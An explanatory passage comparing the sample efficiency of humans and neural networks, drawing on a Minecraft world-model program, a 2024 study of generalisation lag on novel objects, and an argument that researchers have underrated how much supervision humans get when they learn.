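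Dreamer 4, a 2025 program, used a separate world model to learn to collect diamonds in Minecraft. It learned from 2,500 hours of recorded human play, without playing the game itself during training. Most training of large language models doesn't use a separate world model in this way, so Knoche expects a good deal of improvement from adding one.

Byrnes doesn't think this makes the comparison with people fair. If a chess program played 100 real games and 40 million imagined ones, he would still want to count the 40 million. A person has to stop attending to the world to imagine a game, and can imagine only so many in a lifetime. The right count depends on the purpose. Someone worried about real crashes should count only real driving, while someone trying to work out whether the brain has a better algorithm should count imagined driving too.

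### Starting from the same place

A cleaner comparison would give people and networks similar preparation and then the same new examples. Huber, Mast and Wichmann (2024) came close to this in *Immediate generalisation in humans but a generalisation lag in deep neural networks*. They generated three families of lumpy objects that nobody had seen before, and used networks already trained on ImageNet to approximate adults' knowledge of ordinary objects. People and networks then went through the same 36 labelled pictures six times and were tested on 51 new pictures after each round.

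| Learner | Training pictures, final round | New pictures |
|---|---|---|
| People | 79% | 75% |
| Three older networks | 93% | 76% |
| Three newer networks | 96% | 83% |

The networks needed no more examples than people did, but the researchers put more weight on the gap between performance on the training pictures and on new ones. For people, this gap stayed small throughout, averaging 0.2 percentage points, while the networks' gaps ranged from 6 to 23 points. The networks seemed to learn details of the particular pictures first and more general features later.

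Despite this lag, the networks, like people, were already doing better than chance on new pictures by the second round. Part of their gap arose because they memorised the training pictures better than people did, which is hardly a handicap if they do as well on the new ones. The lag could still matter if an engineer judged a network by its training score or stopped training too early.

The study was also small, and its analysis covered only seven of the 12 participants, because one began above chance and four showed no clear sign of learning. Leaving out those four makes people look better, but the networks also benefit, because their figures for new pictures come from each network's best round. Even so, networks with suitable preparation learned a narrow task from 36 examples, which is hard to reconcile with a general claim that networks need thousands of times as many examples as people.

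Hernandez-Garcia (2020) argues in *Rethinking supervised learning* that AI researchers have overstated how much people and other animals learn without supervision. Parents, for example, point at things and name them for their children, and young zebra finches use feedback from adult females as they learn to sing.

Hernandez-Garcia makes a similar argument about unfamiliar cases. Adults are expert at recognising faces but do much worse when the faces are upside down, apparently because they rarely see them that way. With enough practice, people can learn to recognise unfamiliar artificial objects from many angles. Turning a picture upside down is a simple change that removes no information, and engineers prepare networks for much the same kind of unusual case by adding rotated pictures to the training set.
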